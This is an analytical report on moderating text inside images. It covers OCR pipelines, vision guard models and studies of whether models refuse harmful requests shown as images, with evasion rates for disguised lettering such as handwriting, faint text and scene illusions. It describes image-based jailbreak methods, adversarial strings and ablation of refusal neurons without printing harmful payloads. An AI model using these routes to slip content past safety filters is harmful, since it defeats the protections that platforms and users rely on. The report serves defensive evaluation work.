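A moderation system can fail to combine the evidence even when the words are easy to read. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) concerns 15 posts from October and November 2024 that Meta removed under its nudity rules and restored after the Board raised them. Meta had improved its detection of text on images in 2021 and added a classifier for health content. In nine of the posts, users had typed hashtags about breast cancer or mastectomy, which can be read without OCR, so poor text recognition can't explain those nine removals. The Board thought Meta should also audit a sample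 of its automated removals and guarantee human review of appeals.

### OpenAI's screenshot tests in 2023

An OCR pipeline can also protect an AI assistant. In 2024, dybe reported that some organisations were moderating the text in images before sending the images to a language model, which kept harmful requests out and saved the cost of processing them.

OpenAI described a similar check in September 2023, when it released GPT-4V. It had converted a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to see whether they would work as images. OpenAI wrote that its text-based methods for finding jailbreaks failed when the text was inside an image, so it had to rely on the model's own vision.

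OpenAI nevertheless restored some text-based checking by adding an OCR tool that extracted any words from an image. The company then calculated moderation scores for those words, in addition to checking the typed prompt. OpenAI presented this as one of several measures, and it had also trained the model to refuse more reliably.

In one internal test, OpenAI took requests that the system should refuse from an existing text dataset and sent them as plain screenshots. The system refused all of them, which was OpenAI's target. OpenAI credited the model's training and its refusal system together, so the result doesn't show how much the OCR check contributed. It also doesn't show how often the system wrongly refuses harmless screenshots from ordinary users, because OpenAI reported no matching test with harmless ones.

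GPT-4V sometimes merged two nearby labels in a scientific diagram into a term that didn't exist, and it could miss characters altogether. Newer models read much better, but the example shows that vision models can make layout errors too, as OCR pipelines do.

### Planning for the limits of a service

OpenAI's moderation model checks only text for hate, so to check a screenshot, a developer must extract the words with separate OCR software and submit them as text. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced image support for six categories covering violence, self-harm and sexual content, and said the company was working to add more. The documentation in late 2026 still lists the same six.

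The result includes a field that lists the types of input each score applies to. Developers can use it to distinguish an image that scored 0 for hate from one that the model never assessed for hate. When a developer requests moderation together with a generated reply, the service can return an error instead of scores. Software that treats a missing score as a pass would then let the content through. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that they may have to adjust their thresholds when it updates the model.

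Microsoft's multimodal service includes optional OCR and accepts up to 1,000 characters of attached text. It returns a severity of 0, 2, 4 or 6 for each category. The sample response in Microsoft's guide contains no transcript, so a developer who gets a 0 can't tell whether the service extracted the text and rated it safe or failed to extract it. Running separate OCR software on a sample of images would help show which happened.

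To get around the limit of 1,000 characters read from each image, a builder can cut a long screenshot into pieces and submit them separately, overlapping them so that each sentence appears whole in at least one piece. A screenshot with 2,600 characters would need at least three pieces. But each additional piece increases the chance of a false alarm. If the false positive rate is 2% per piece and errors are independent, a harmless screenshot cut into three pieces has a 5.9% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

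For animated files, the service analyses only the first frame, so it misses any words that appear later. A developer can extract more frames and send each as a still image. Checking every frame would be expensive, and Facebook found in 2018 that doing so for every video was not practical. Taking one frame per second would cost less but could miss a word that appears for half a second.

Size limits can also cause losses. Microsoft accepts images of up to 4 MB and 7,200 pixels a side, while OpenAI accepts files of up to 20 MB. A 10 MB photograph would need compressing or shrinking for Microsoft's service, which could make small letters illegible. Cropping the picture into full-resolution sections would preserve them but require more requests.

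Microsoft's documents are also inconsistent about what the service checks. The *Transparency Note* says that it scans images and text for hate, while the developer guide lists hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The note lists eight supported languages for Microsoft's moderation services as a whole: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. A platform whose users post in Arabic or Hindi would need to test the service on those languages before relying on it, even if its OCR software transcribes them correctly.

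## How does a vision guard judge text without a separate OCR step?

A vision guard takes an image and a written policy and returns a verdict without first transcribing any text in the image. A fairly simple example is ShieldGemma 2, which Google built from the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, its open vision-language model, and trained to check photographs and generated images against a policy (*ShieldGemma 2*, 2025).

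### From pixels to a verdict

Gemma 3 resizes the picture to 896 by 896 pixels. Its vision encoder divides the resized picture into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that reflects the patch's content and surroundings. The encoder produces 4,096 lists per picture, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), so each patch must be 14 by 14 pixels. To reduce computation, the model averages the lists in blocks of four by four, which leaves 256.

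A projection layer then converts the 256 lists into the form that the language model uses for text tokens, which are words or parts of words. These "image tokens" come before the prompt in the same sequence. ShieldGemma 2's prompt contains one policy and a question about whether the image violates it, and the model must start its answer with "Yes" or "No".

The software turns the probabilities of those two words into a score. Leaving out a setting that makes scores more or less extreme, the formula is:

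score = (P(Yes) + α) / (P(Yes) + P(No) + 2α)

The constant α pulls the score towards 0.5, most strongly when both probabilities are low. If P(Yes) is 0.30, P(No) is 0.60 and α is 0, the score is 0.33. An operator would flag this picture with a threshold of 0.3 but not with one of 0.5.

Checking a picture against three policies takes three requests, although the operator can store the part they share and reuse it. Other guards accept several rules at once. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a family of such guards, made by the Chinese company Ant Group, that name the rule a picture breaks.

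### Where the reading happens

To read text in an image, the encoder has to preserve the shapes of the letters, and the language model has to recover the words from the encoder's output. In Peng and colleagues' experiments with hidden text, retraining only the language model barely improved transcription, which shows how much can depend on the encoder.

Researchers have also located part of the process inside the language model. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens the model uses to produce the next one. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) found that certain heads consistently focus on the patches containing the relevant words, and that adjusting their attention could improve answers to questions about text in images. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found that, in two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, these "OCR heads" overlap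 with the heads that copy typed text from a prompt. Extra OCR training mostly changed the strength of existing heads. The model therefore seems to transcribe an image partly by copying from image tokens.

Both studies looked at models that were transcribing text or answering questions. A guard that answers only "Yes" or "No" doesn't have to transcribe anything, so the studies don't establish that it reads every word before giving a verdict. It might react to one or two prominent words, or to the general look of a poster.

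Some models have no separate encoder. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, a single layer converts blocks of 48 by 48 pixels into tokens. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), this layer has 35 million parameters and replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder. The model still scored 88.4 out of 100 on questions about infographics, compared with 92.0 for the largest Gemma 4 model, which has an encoder. Almost all the reading in the smaller model must therefore happen in the language model.

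Whichever part of a vision guard reads the text, the guard may not produce a transcript, so a reviewer handling an appeal can't look up which words it recognised. If ShieldGemma 2 gives the umbrella screenshot a score of 0.05, it may have read the sentence and classified it as harmless, or the text may have been too blurred in its input to recognise. The operator can ask a vision-language model for a transcript in a separate request, but that transcript shows what the model can read when told to transcribe, which may differ from what influenced the verdict.

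Some guards write an explanation with their verdict. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that reasons step by step before it answers, and SingGuard has an optional slow mode that summarises the content and checks each rule. The explanation may quote the words in the picture, but it isn't a reliable record of how the guard reached its verdict. The SingGuard team found that when a model began its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", the reasoning that followed could simply rationalise that word, so they changed the training to weaken this effect.

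Explanations also take time. SingGuard needs 7.28 seconds per item in slow mode and 0.43 seconds in fast mode. Its average F1 on image benchmarks rises only from 0.906 to 0.912 in return. (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.)

*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) partially shows what vision-language models represent internally. The researchers used the weights of the OCR heads in four models to put into words the content of image tokens from parts of the picture without text. The method therefore gives a rough description of what a token represents rather than a transcript. It also requires access to the model's weights, which users of a commercial service don't have.

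### What shrinking does to small letters

Suppose a user uploads a screenshot 3,000 pixels square, with letters 12 pixels high. Gemma 3 shrinks it to 896 pixels a side, about 30% of its original width, which leaves the letters 3.6 pixels high. A lower-case "e" has three horizontal strokes separated by two gaps, so it needs at least five rows of pixels to be clear. At 3.6 pixels the strokes run together, and the model can only infer the letter from its outline and the letters around it.

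The averaging step compresses the text further. Each of the 256 image tokens covers a square about 188 pixels wide in the original screenshot. If the lines are 18 pixels apart and the average letter is 6 pixels wide, that square holds about ten lines of 31 characters, so one token would have to represent more than 300 characters.

The picture's shape also matters, because forcing a non-square picture into a square distorts the letters. If the screenshot is 3,000 pixels wide and 1,500 high, the letters are now 7.2 pixels high, but a letter that was 8 pixels wide shrinks to 2.4. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that large or non-square pictures can lead to "unreadable text" and make small objects disappear.

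Google measured the effect of resolution by training a small model with each of three encoders, which took images 256, 448 and 896 pixels a side. Scores on questions about scanned documents rose with resolution, from 31.9 to 45.4 to 59.8 out of 100, even though the language model received 256 tokens from every encoder.

### Cutting up the picture or using more tokens

One remedy is tiling, which cuts a large picture into pieces and scales each piece to the size the encoder expects. Gemma 3 has a version called Pan & Scan, which cuts the picture into equal pieces that don't overlap. The operator can limit the number of pieces or turn Pan & Scan off to save time. With nine pieces, each piece of the square screenshot is 1,000 pixels a side and the letters remain 10.8 pixels high.

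On the largest Gemma 3 model, Pan & Scan raised the score for questions about infographics from 59.4 to 76.4 and for questions about documents from 85.6 to 90.4. The gain on text in everyday photographs was only 1.6 points, perhaps because signs and labels are often large enough to read after the image is shrunk. Cutting an image into tiles can also split a word between two of them. Tiling doesn't help with the hidden messages that Qu and colleagues studied, where the letters fill much of the picture and fine detail distracts from them.

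Newer models can also accept a larger picture whole. Gemma 4 roughly preserves the picture's proportions and lets the operator choose a limit of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 image tokens. Each token covers 48 by 48 pixels of the resized picture, so the limit determines how much the picture must shrink. The table applies Google's resizing rules to the square screenshot.

| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Image tokens | Letter height |
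|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, whole picture | 896 × 896 | 256 | 3.6 pixels |
| Gemma 3, nine pieces | nine of 896 × 896 | 2,304 | 10.8 pixels |
| Gemma 4, limit of 280 | 768 × 768 | 256 | 3.1 pixels |
| Gemma 4, limit of 1,120 | 1,584 × 1,584 | 1,089 | 6.3 pixels |

A newer model is thus no better for this screenshot if the operator chooses a low limit. In Google's own tests, when the limit was lowered from 1,120 to 280, the largest Gemma 4 model lost 9.2 points on infographics but only 1.1 on MMMU Pro, a general test of reasoning about images. The model without an encoder lost 29.7 points on infographics and 1.4 on MMMU Pro. An operator who checked a lower limit only on general tests could easily miss the damage to reading.

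Splitting an image into nine pieces for extra detail takes nine runs of the encoder and gives the language model nine times as many image tokens. At 256 tokens per image, the billion images a day that Facebook was searching in 2018 would come to 256 billion tokens a day, or 2.3 trillion with nine pieces per image. A platform could avoid most of this computation by running a lightweight text detector first and using the high setting only for pictures that seem to contain small print, but it would then depend on the detector, as an OCR pipeline does.

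Developers limit resolution during training for the same reason. Zhu and colleagues capped training images at about 1.6 million pixels, which would leave the letters in the square screenshot 5 pixels high. They capped each video frame at about 50,000 pixels, equivalent to 224 by 224. Subtitles 40 pixels high in an ordinary high-definition video would shrink to about 6 pixels.

### What the training examples teach

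A guard that reads every word in a harmful image may still pass it if its training didn't cover that kind of harm. Google trained ShieldGemma 2 on three policies, which forbid sexually explicit, violent and dangerous content. An operator can write another policy into the prompt, such as one against hate, but Google did not fine-tune the model for it.

How Google collected its examples probably also affects how well the guard handles words. For each policy, Google generated about 10,000 pictures, varying features such as topic, setting, region and artistic style. It then added 120,000 real pictures from the web, chosen by running a text classifier on their captions and keeping those with at least a 10% probability of a violation. This method tends to skip pictures that contain harmful words but have harmless captions, and a guard needs to learn from such pictures to moderate screenshots. Another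 Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, labelled the training pictures by applying the written policies, so the guard may also have learned any errors that Gemini made in reading them.

Google states that ShieldGemma 2 is not meant to evaluate harm that "emerges pragmatically from the interplay of different modalities co-existing within one image". An innocent photograph that becomes harmful because of its caption is therefore outside its scope. This limit does not exclude all text. A poster that encourages people to build explosives would still break the policy on dangerous content, whether the message is in the drawing or the lettering. A slur on a blank background would fall outside the default policies because none of them covers hate.

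Ant Group trained SingGuard more broadly, using about 600,000 examples with images, including hateful memes, and 2.5 million text examples. It also varied the rules between examples so that the model would learn to follow the policy in the prompt instead of a fixed list of harms. This only partly worked. When a new rule prohibited something previously acceptable, SingGuard enforced it in 57% of test cases in slow mode, compared with 38% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. An operator who adds a rule about words in pictures should therefore test whether the guard applies it.

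### Results on memes and other pictures

Ant Group tested SingGuard and other models on six image collections, giving them only the pixels. One was Hateful Memes, where the models had to read each caption from the picture. SingGuard's three sizes had F1 scores between 0.847 and 0.857. The best open model, an earlier guard called GuardReasoner-VL, scored 0.868.

The SingGuard paper states that no model exceeded 0.87 on memes, but its own results include 0.878 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 0.872 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both are general models, so the statement is true only of the dedicated guards. They beat SingGuard on memes even though their averages across the six collections were at least nine points lower, which suggests that a good average is a poor predictor of performance on images containing text.

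ShieldGemma 2 scored an F1 of 0.821 on memes, its best result on any of the six collections, even though it was not trained on a hate policy and excludes harm that arises from a caption and a scene together. LlavaGuard, another open guard, scored only 0.659, although its standard policy covers hate. If half the memes were hateful, a model that flagged every one would score 0.667, so LlavaGuard and the two versions of Meta's Llama Guard in the test, at 0.650 and 0.674, may have done no better than that. F1 alone doesn't show whether ShieldGemma 2 was recognising hate or flagging too much, which would require separate precision and recall figures.

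Zhu and colleagues did not test GuardReasoner-Omni on a meme benchmark. Their five image benchmarks include only one that Ant Group also used, UnsafeBench, a broad collection of photographs and generated pictures. The table shows results for the largest model in each family.

| Benchmark | SingGuard-8B (F1) | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B (F1) | Does it test reading words in the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
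| Hateful Memes | 0.857 | – | Yes, together with understanding the scene |
| UnsafeBench | 0.788 | 0.817 | Perhaps for some pictures, with no separate score |
| VLGuard | – | 0.752 | Perhaps for some pictures, with no separate score |
| LlavaGuard's test set | – | 0.711 | Perhaps for some pictures, with no separate score |
| Pornography | 0.919 | – | No |
| Weapons | 0.972 | – | No |
| Crime scenes | 0.923 | – | No |
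| Violence | 1.000 | – | No |
| HoliSafe | – | 0.926 | Not specifically, and typed text comes with each picture |
| SPA-VL | – | 0.996 | Not specifically, and typed text comes with each picture |

Only Hateful Memes clearly depends on reading, since a guard that couldn't read could still recognise weapons and pornography. The captions in Hateful Memes are usually large and clear, so a good score is little evidence that a guard can read small print in a screenshot.

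GuardReasoner-Omni's average F1 of 0.924 on images is an even weaker measure of how well the guard reads text inside them. The average weights each benchmark by its size, and SPA-VL supplies nearly half of the examples. On the three benchmarks that contain only images, the same average is 0.782, compared with 0.756 for the older GuardReasoner-VL. Most of the improvement therefore comes from images with typed text attached. The training data also drew on four of the five benchmark sources, including SPA-VL, so the scores may overstate how well the guard would do on unfamiliar material.

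Comparisons between the two papers are also unreliable. On UnsafeBench, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.485 in Ant Group's tests and 0.183 in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Differences in prompts or labels could explain the gap.

Ant Group's own benchmark gives a better idea of false alarms, because it contains 29,966 harmless pictures on sensitive subjects alongside 10,697 harmful ones. SingGuard-8B caught 96% of the harmful pictures with a precision of 70%, which means it wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless ones. The 4-billion-parameter version has a much higher published precision of 89%, but all four of its figures are identical to those for a multilingual text test elsewhere in the paper. Its accuracy also doesn't fit the number of pictures, so the row is probably a copying error.

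## Do models judge the same words differently when they arrive as an image?

Early research suggested that a vision-language model could refuse a typed request but help with it when the same words arrived as an image. Developers had mostly used typed requests to teach these models to refuse, and a common explanation was that this training did not carry over to images. The best-known evidence comes from *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2023), which found that six open models complied with an average of 82.5% of harmful requests shown as images. The paper attributed this to a lack of safety training for visual input.

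Even then, the belief wasn't true of every model. In a 2023 test by OpenAI, GPT-4V refused every harmful request sent as a plain screenshot. Many newer open models also refuse most harmful requests written in images. In the largest recent comparison, models gave harmful help more often when the request was typed than when it appeared in an image.

### How refusals carry over from text

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open models on 472 harmful requests. In one condition, they typed the request with no picture. In another, they put the harmful words in a picture and typed only a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity shown. In a third, they asked the same neutral question about a picture of a harmful scene. GPT-4o labelled each reply as a refusal or not. The table shows six of the models and the averages for all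 ten.

| Model | Refused when typed | Refused as words in a picture | Refused as a harmful scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |
| Average of all ten | 92.6% | 87.5% | 65.3% |

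Eight of the ten models refused less often when the words were in a picture, but the average difference was only about five points. Harmful scenes without words were a much bigger weakness.

The researchers also looked for individual neurons that cause refusals. They replaced each candidate neuron's activity with its average on harmless requests and checked whether a refusal became less likely. Using typed requests, they found an average of 88 such neurons per model, fewer than one in 10,000. Holding these neurons at their harmless-request average cut refusals of typed requests by 9 to 33 percentage points, and was the only intervention that consistently reduced refusals when the input included a picture. The same search using harmful pictures found between zero and nine neurons per model, and holding those at their average had no systematic effect.

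Once a model recognises the words in a picture, it seems to refuse them through the same mechanism it uses for typed words. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) supports this. The paper took a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing typed requests and strengthened it while models processed images. The models refused more unsafe requests, although the method used no image examples. Strengthening the pattern at some layers also made them refuse safe requests.

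When Li and colleagues paired a picture of harmful words with an unrelated, harmless question, the models refused between 10.6% and 59.9% of the time, compared with at most 6.1% for harmless questions without a picture. Those refusals are mostly false alarms for an assistant. But a platform's moderator should flag the picture whatever question comes with it, so the same sensitivity could be useful in a vision guard.

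### The same instruction, typed and shown

Wang and colleagues compared typed and rendered instructions on a much larger scale with MMJailBench. They combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of phrasing the request, five kinds of context picture and two ways of delivering the instruction. This gave 16,320 requests per model and 261,120 replies from 16 models. They typed the instruction and attached the context picture for half of the requests, and for the rest they rendered the instruction as clear lettering in an image together with the same context picture.

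The comparison is fairer when both halves include a picture, because even an unrelated picture can affect refusals. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that such a picture shifted the point at which models refuse, even when the prompt told them to ignore it. In a test by Wang and colleagues, adding a blank picture raised average compliance by only 2.2 points, while pictures relevant to the task raised it by 8 to 13 points.

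GPT-5 scored every reply for harm from 1 to 5, and Wang and colleagues counted a score of 4 or 5, which requires actionable help, as compliance. GPT-5 also flagged replies in which the model had misunderstood the request. This allowed the researchers to calculate a conditional compliance rate:

conditional rate = harmful replies / (all replies − misunderstood requests)

Models complied with 50.70% of typed harmful requests and misunderstood 0.37%. Per 10,000 requests, excluding the 37 they misunderstood gives a conditional compliance rate of 5,070 / 9,963, or 50.89%. When the instructions were in images, models complied with 40.59% and misunderstood 4.14%, so the conditional rate was 4,059 / 9,586, or 42.34%.

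Excluding misunderstandings therefore narrows the gap from 10.1 points to about 8.5, so failure to understand the image explains only about 15% of the difference. This correction is rough because GPT-5 disagreed with human experts about misunderstandings in 3.7% of the cases they checked, almost as large as the share of image requests that the correction removes. GPT-5 also counted it as a misunderstanding when a model merely transcribed the picture, even though the model had clearly read the words.

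Typed instructions produced more harmful help in all 18 subcategories of harm, with gaps from 5.8 points for unlicensed medical and legal advice to 12.5 for disinformation. The gap varied far more between models, from 0.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 34.3 for Gemini 3 Flash, 34.6 for Kimi K2.5 and 50.5 for LLaVA-OneVision 1.5.

Wang and colleagues report the size of the gap between each model's compliance rates for typed instructions and for images, but not which rate was higher, though this can be worked out for some models. The 16 gaps average 13.3 points, but the average compliance rate was only 10.1 points higher for typed instructions, so some models must have complied more with images. Those models' gaps add up to about 25 points. The three largest gaps each exceed that total, so those three models must have complied more with typed instructions. For Gemini 3 Flash,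 the published figures imply compliance of about 47% with typed instructions and 13% with images.

Those three models account for most of the average difference. The other 13 complied with typed instructions only about three percentage points more often than with image instructions on average, and at least two of them complied more often with images. Misunderstanding can't fully explain the three large gaps, because those three models together gave about 9,700 fewer harmful replies to image instructions than to typed ones, while all 16 models together misunderstood only about 5,400 image instructions.

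Wang and colleagues conclude that putting an instruction in an image does not consistently raise compliance. The phrasing of the request mattered more, with over 40 points between the most and least effective phrasings. A developer who tests only one phrasing could mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the image.

### Legibility and missing guardrails

Researchers at the networking company Cisco found a similar split between models in *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026). They sent 1,000 harmful prompts to four models, first as typed text and then as images of black lettering in 12 sizes on a white background.

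| Model | Compliance when typed | Highest compliance at any letter size | Compliance with the smallest letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 23.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 15.0% |

Compliance rose steeply as the letters became readable, then levelled off at a font size of about 10 to 12 pixels. Heavy blur cut Claude's compliance from 18.0% to 0.7% and Mistral's from 74.5% to 26.7%. Low compliance on text that is hard to read is therefore not evidence of good judgement. But legibility doesn't explain the differences between models at larger font sizes, where GPT-4o complied with 6 to 8% of the prompts and Mistral with about three-quarters.

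Rotating the text affected every model except GPT-4o. Claude's compliance fell from 18.0% to 8.3% at a 30-degree tilt, a slightly larger proportional drop than Mistral's, although the paper describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation.

The choice of prompts also exaggerates GPT-4o's gap. All the prompts contained jailbreaks written for typed input, and 229 of them used character strings that an algorithm had optimised for that format. GPT-4o complied with 76.4% of these 229 prompts when they were typed and 4.9% when they were shown as images, which accounts for nearly 60% of its overall drop. On the 582 prompts that the dataset labels simply as jailbreaks, its compliance fell only from 10.1% to 2.2%. Claude's fell from 42.8% to 21.0% on the same prompts, so its gap depends less on the optimised strings.

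Balakrishnan and colleagues turned off the provider's guardrails for the three commercial models and ran the Qwen model themselves. Their results therefore apply to the models alone, not to a protected service as a customer would experience it. With guardrails on, a text filter might block the typed prompt but miss the same words in a picture, which could shrink or even reverse the gap between typed text and images.

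The compliance rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with about 9% of requests in MMJailBench, far less than in Cisco's typed test. Cisco's judge, GPT-4o, counted any information that could help someone with malicious intent as compliance, even if it came with warnings, whereas MMJailBench counted only actionable help. The two studies also used different prompts, and Cisco's typed prompts had no picture attached. Compliance varied widely between models in both studies, so an operator can't predict from either average how its own model will behave.

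### Image safety scores for newer models

OpenAI now publishes separate safety scores for requests that include images. The figures below, from the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), show the share of replies that were not unsafe. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Extremism | 98.4% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
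| Self-harm | 98.4% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Erotic content | 99.9% | 98.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI says the small declines are not statistically significant. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports generally better results than Sol's, with a decline on hate that is also not significant. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card Sensitive Conversations* covers two more categories. A GPT-5 version from October 2025 scored 98.6% for illicit requests and 99.5% for attack planning.

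These high scores don't show whether the models treat typed words and words in images alike. Each test request combines typed text with an image, and the harm may come from either or from the combination. OpenAI doesn't report results for the same requests in typed form. A model that misread a picture and gave an irrelevant reply would also count as safe.

Google's reporting has a similar gap. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* lists typed and image inputs separately, but only as changes from Gemini 2.5 Flash (−3.1% and −2.3%, respectively). Without the underlying rates, readers can't compare the two kinds of input. Either company could answer the question by running the same requests as text and as images and publishing both results.

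### Reading the words and working on them

A model can read an image correctly and still handle its content badly. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separated these two stages by presenting the same tasks to seven models in five ways. The tasks tested maths, knowledge, coding and reading comprehension, not moderation. The table shows the percentage of school maths problems that four of the models solved.

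| Input | GPT-5.2 | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything typed | 95.8 | 78.0 | 93.6 | 3.8 |
| Everything in an image | 96.5 | 42.5 | 30.7 | 8.1 |
| Problem in an image, instruction typed | 85.1 | 49.5 | 39.6 | 4.9 |
| Same image, transcribe and solve in one reply | 77.9 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| Same image, transcribe first and solve in a second request | 68.2 | 87.9 | 94.8 | 55.1 |

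In the last condition, the model transcribes the image, and the researchers then give it the transcript as typed text. Qwen3-VL-8B solved only 30.7% of the problems from images but 94.8% from its own transcripts. It must therefore have been able to read nearly all of the problems but had difficulty solving them directly from the images.

Models often skipped intermediate steps when the problem was in an image. Qwen3-VL-8B's replies averaged 618 characters for typed input and 32 for images. Sun and colleagues classified 4,195 errors. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors with images and 11.1% of those with typed text, while the shares for faulty reasoning and missing knowledge hardly changed. Across models and tasks, how accurately a model transcribed images was only weakly related to how well it solved problems from them.

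The researchers closed most of the gap by training Qwen3-VL-8B on its own worked solutions. They paired correct solutions it had written for typed problems with images of the same problems, and trained only the language part of the model. Its score on images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. The vision encoder was unchanged, so it must already have been passing on enough information. With the hidden text that Peng and colleagues studied, the encoder was the obstacle, so plain print and disguised lettering can need different remedies.

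Transcribing first beat the image-only condition in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task that Sun and colleagues report for four of the sets, which cover maths, science and general knowledge. But GPT-5.2 solved 96.5% of the maths problems from images and only 68.2% from its own transcripts. On a set of science questions, InternVL3-8B fell from 90.3% to 70.7%. Some models also scored zero on coding tasks after transcribing them, probably because the transcripts lost the indentation that Python code needs.

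Pixtral's results suggest that its scores depended on more than reading. It solved 3.8% of the maths problems when they were typed and 55.1% from its own transcripts, although a transcript can't contain more information than the original. The request to solve them from transcripts may have led it to write out its working or to put the answer in the expected form.

Asking for the transcript and the answer in a single reply usually worked poorly. InternVL3-8B and Pixtral both scored zero on the multiple-choice science questions this way. Random guessing would have got some right, so the models probably didn't answer in a form the scoring software could recognise.

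Real documents produced different results from plain renderings. All five models that Sun and colleagues tested on scientific papers answered more questions correctly from images of the pages than from typed text. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 51.9% with text to 77.3% with images. The researchers suggest that real pages are more like the models' training data than artificial black-on-white images are. A moderation test made only of such artificial images could therefore be a poor measure of how well a model handles ordinary screenshots.

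The shorter replies may also help explain why the safety studies seem to disagree. Li and colleagues found slightly fewer refusals when harmful words were in pictures, while Wang and colleagues found less harmful help. Both could be true if a model given an image sometimes doesn't refuse but gives too little detail to count as complying. This is a guess, because the studies used different requests and mostly different models. A simple test would be to compare the lengths of harmful and harmless replies when the requests arrive as text and as images.

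### Transcribing before judging

A vision guard could use the same two-step method, transcribing the words and then judging the transcript. It would then be judging typed text, the form in which models get most of their safety training. This should help most when the guard can read the words but doesn't apply the policy to them. It can't help when the transcription misses the words, which often happens with distorted lettering.

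Transcription is likely to bring smaller gains in moderation than in maths, because recognising a slur or a direct threat may take almost none of the step-by-step working that a maths problem needs. SingGuard's slow mode, which reasons before giving a verdict, barely improved its average on image benchmarks. Transcription would probably help more with long or indirect messages, where a guard has to connect several sentences before applying a rule.

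Sun and colleagues' results support making separate requests for transcribing and answering, since several models failed when they had to do both in one reply. This takes more time and computation. The second request should also include the original picture, because the transcript loses the layout and scene. But the picture could bring back some of the problems of judging from an image, so an operator should test the second step with and without it.

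To decide whether to transcribe images, an operator can test its guard on the same harmful sentences as typed text, as images and as transcripts of those images. Suppose the guard flags 90 of 100 sentences when typed, 60 as images and 84 from transcripts. Transcription has then recovered 24 of the 30 detections lost when the sentences were shown as images, and misreading probably explains most of the remaining six. If the guard flags only 62 from transcripts, the main problem is misreading, and a higher image resolution or separate OCR software would help more.

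The operator should also run harmless sentences through the same three conditions, to check whether transcription raises false alarms.

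## Which kinds of lettering can people read but moderation models miss?

Transcribing a picture before judging it only helps if the model can read the lettering. Li and colleagues tested this in *Making MLLMs Blind* with SmuggleBench, a set of 1,700 disguised images, nearly all of which GPT-5 passed as safe. Handwriting was the easiest of the nine groups for the three main models, but GPT-5 still missed 95.4% of the handwritten messages and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 60.8%.

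### How SmuggleBench works

The researchers collected about a million candidate images from the web and used software to cluster similar ones. Experts then merged the clusters into nine types of disguise. About two-thirds of the final images came from online communities that try to evade moderation. The researchers made the other 600, which contain faint text or words formed by the shapes of a scene. Three annotators checked each image, and the researchers kept it only if at least two agreed on a clear reading.

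Each model had to transcribe any text it could see and then label the image safe or unsafe, checking for hate speech, pornography, violence and malicious links. Each cell in the table gives the miss rate, followed by the text extraction rate, which is the share of images whose harmful text the model transcribed.

| Type of text (number of images) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
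| Handwritten (200) | 95.4% / 15.8% | 60.8% / 44.4% | 73.0% / 33.7% |
| Stylised or distorted (200) | 100% / 11.1% | 91.0% / 21.1% | 94.5% / 15.6% |
| Very small (200) | 98.0% / 18.2% | 80.0% / 40.2% | 90.0% / 25.1% |
| Partly covered (200) | 98.9% / 9.7% | 82.9% / 22.7% | 89.5% / 19.6% |
| Faint (200) | 99.5% / 4.0% | 96.0% / 5.5% | 96.0% / 6.5% |
| Formed by a scene (400) | 99.5% / 0.3% | 98.8% / 1.8% | 99.0% / 0.8% |
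| Buried in other text (100) | 98.0% / 42.3% | 84.0% / 62.6% | 86.0% / 58.6% |
| Disguised as an everyday object (100) | 99.0% / 58.0% | 87.0% / 72.0% | 94.0% / 69.0% |
| Broken up as a visual puzzle (100) | 99.0% / 35.0% | 80.0% / 58.0% | 91.0% / 52.0% |

The published averages give every group equal weight, whatever its size. This puts Gemini's average extraction rate at 36.5%. Weighting every image equally lowers it to 27.5%, mainly because the scene illusions then count for more.

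### Failing to read and failing to object

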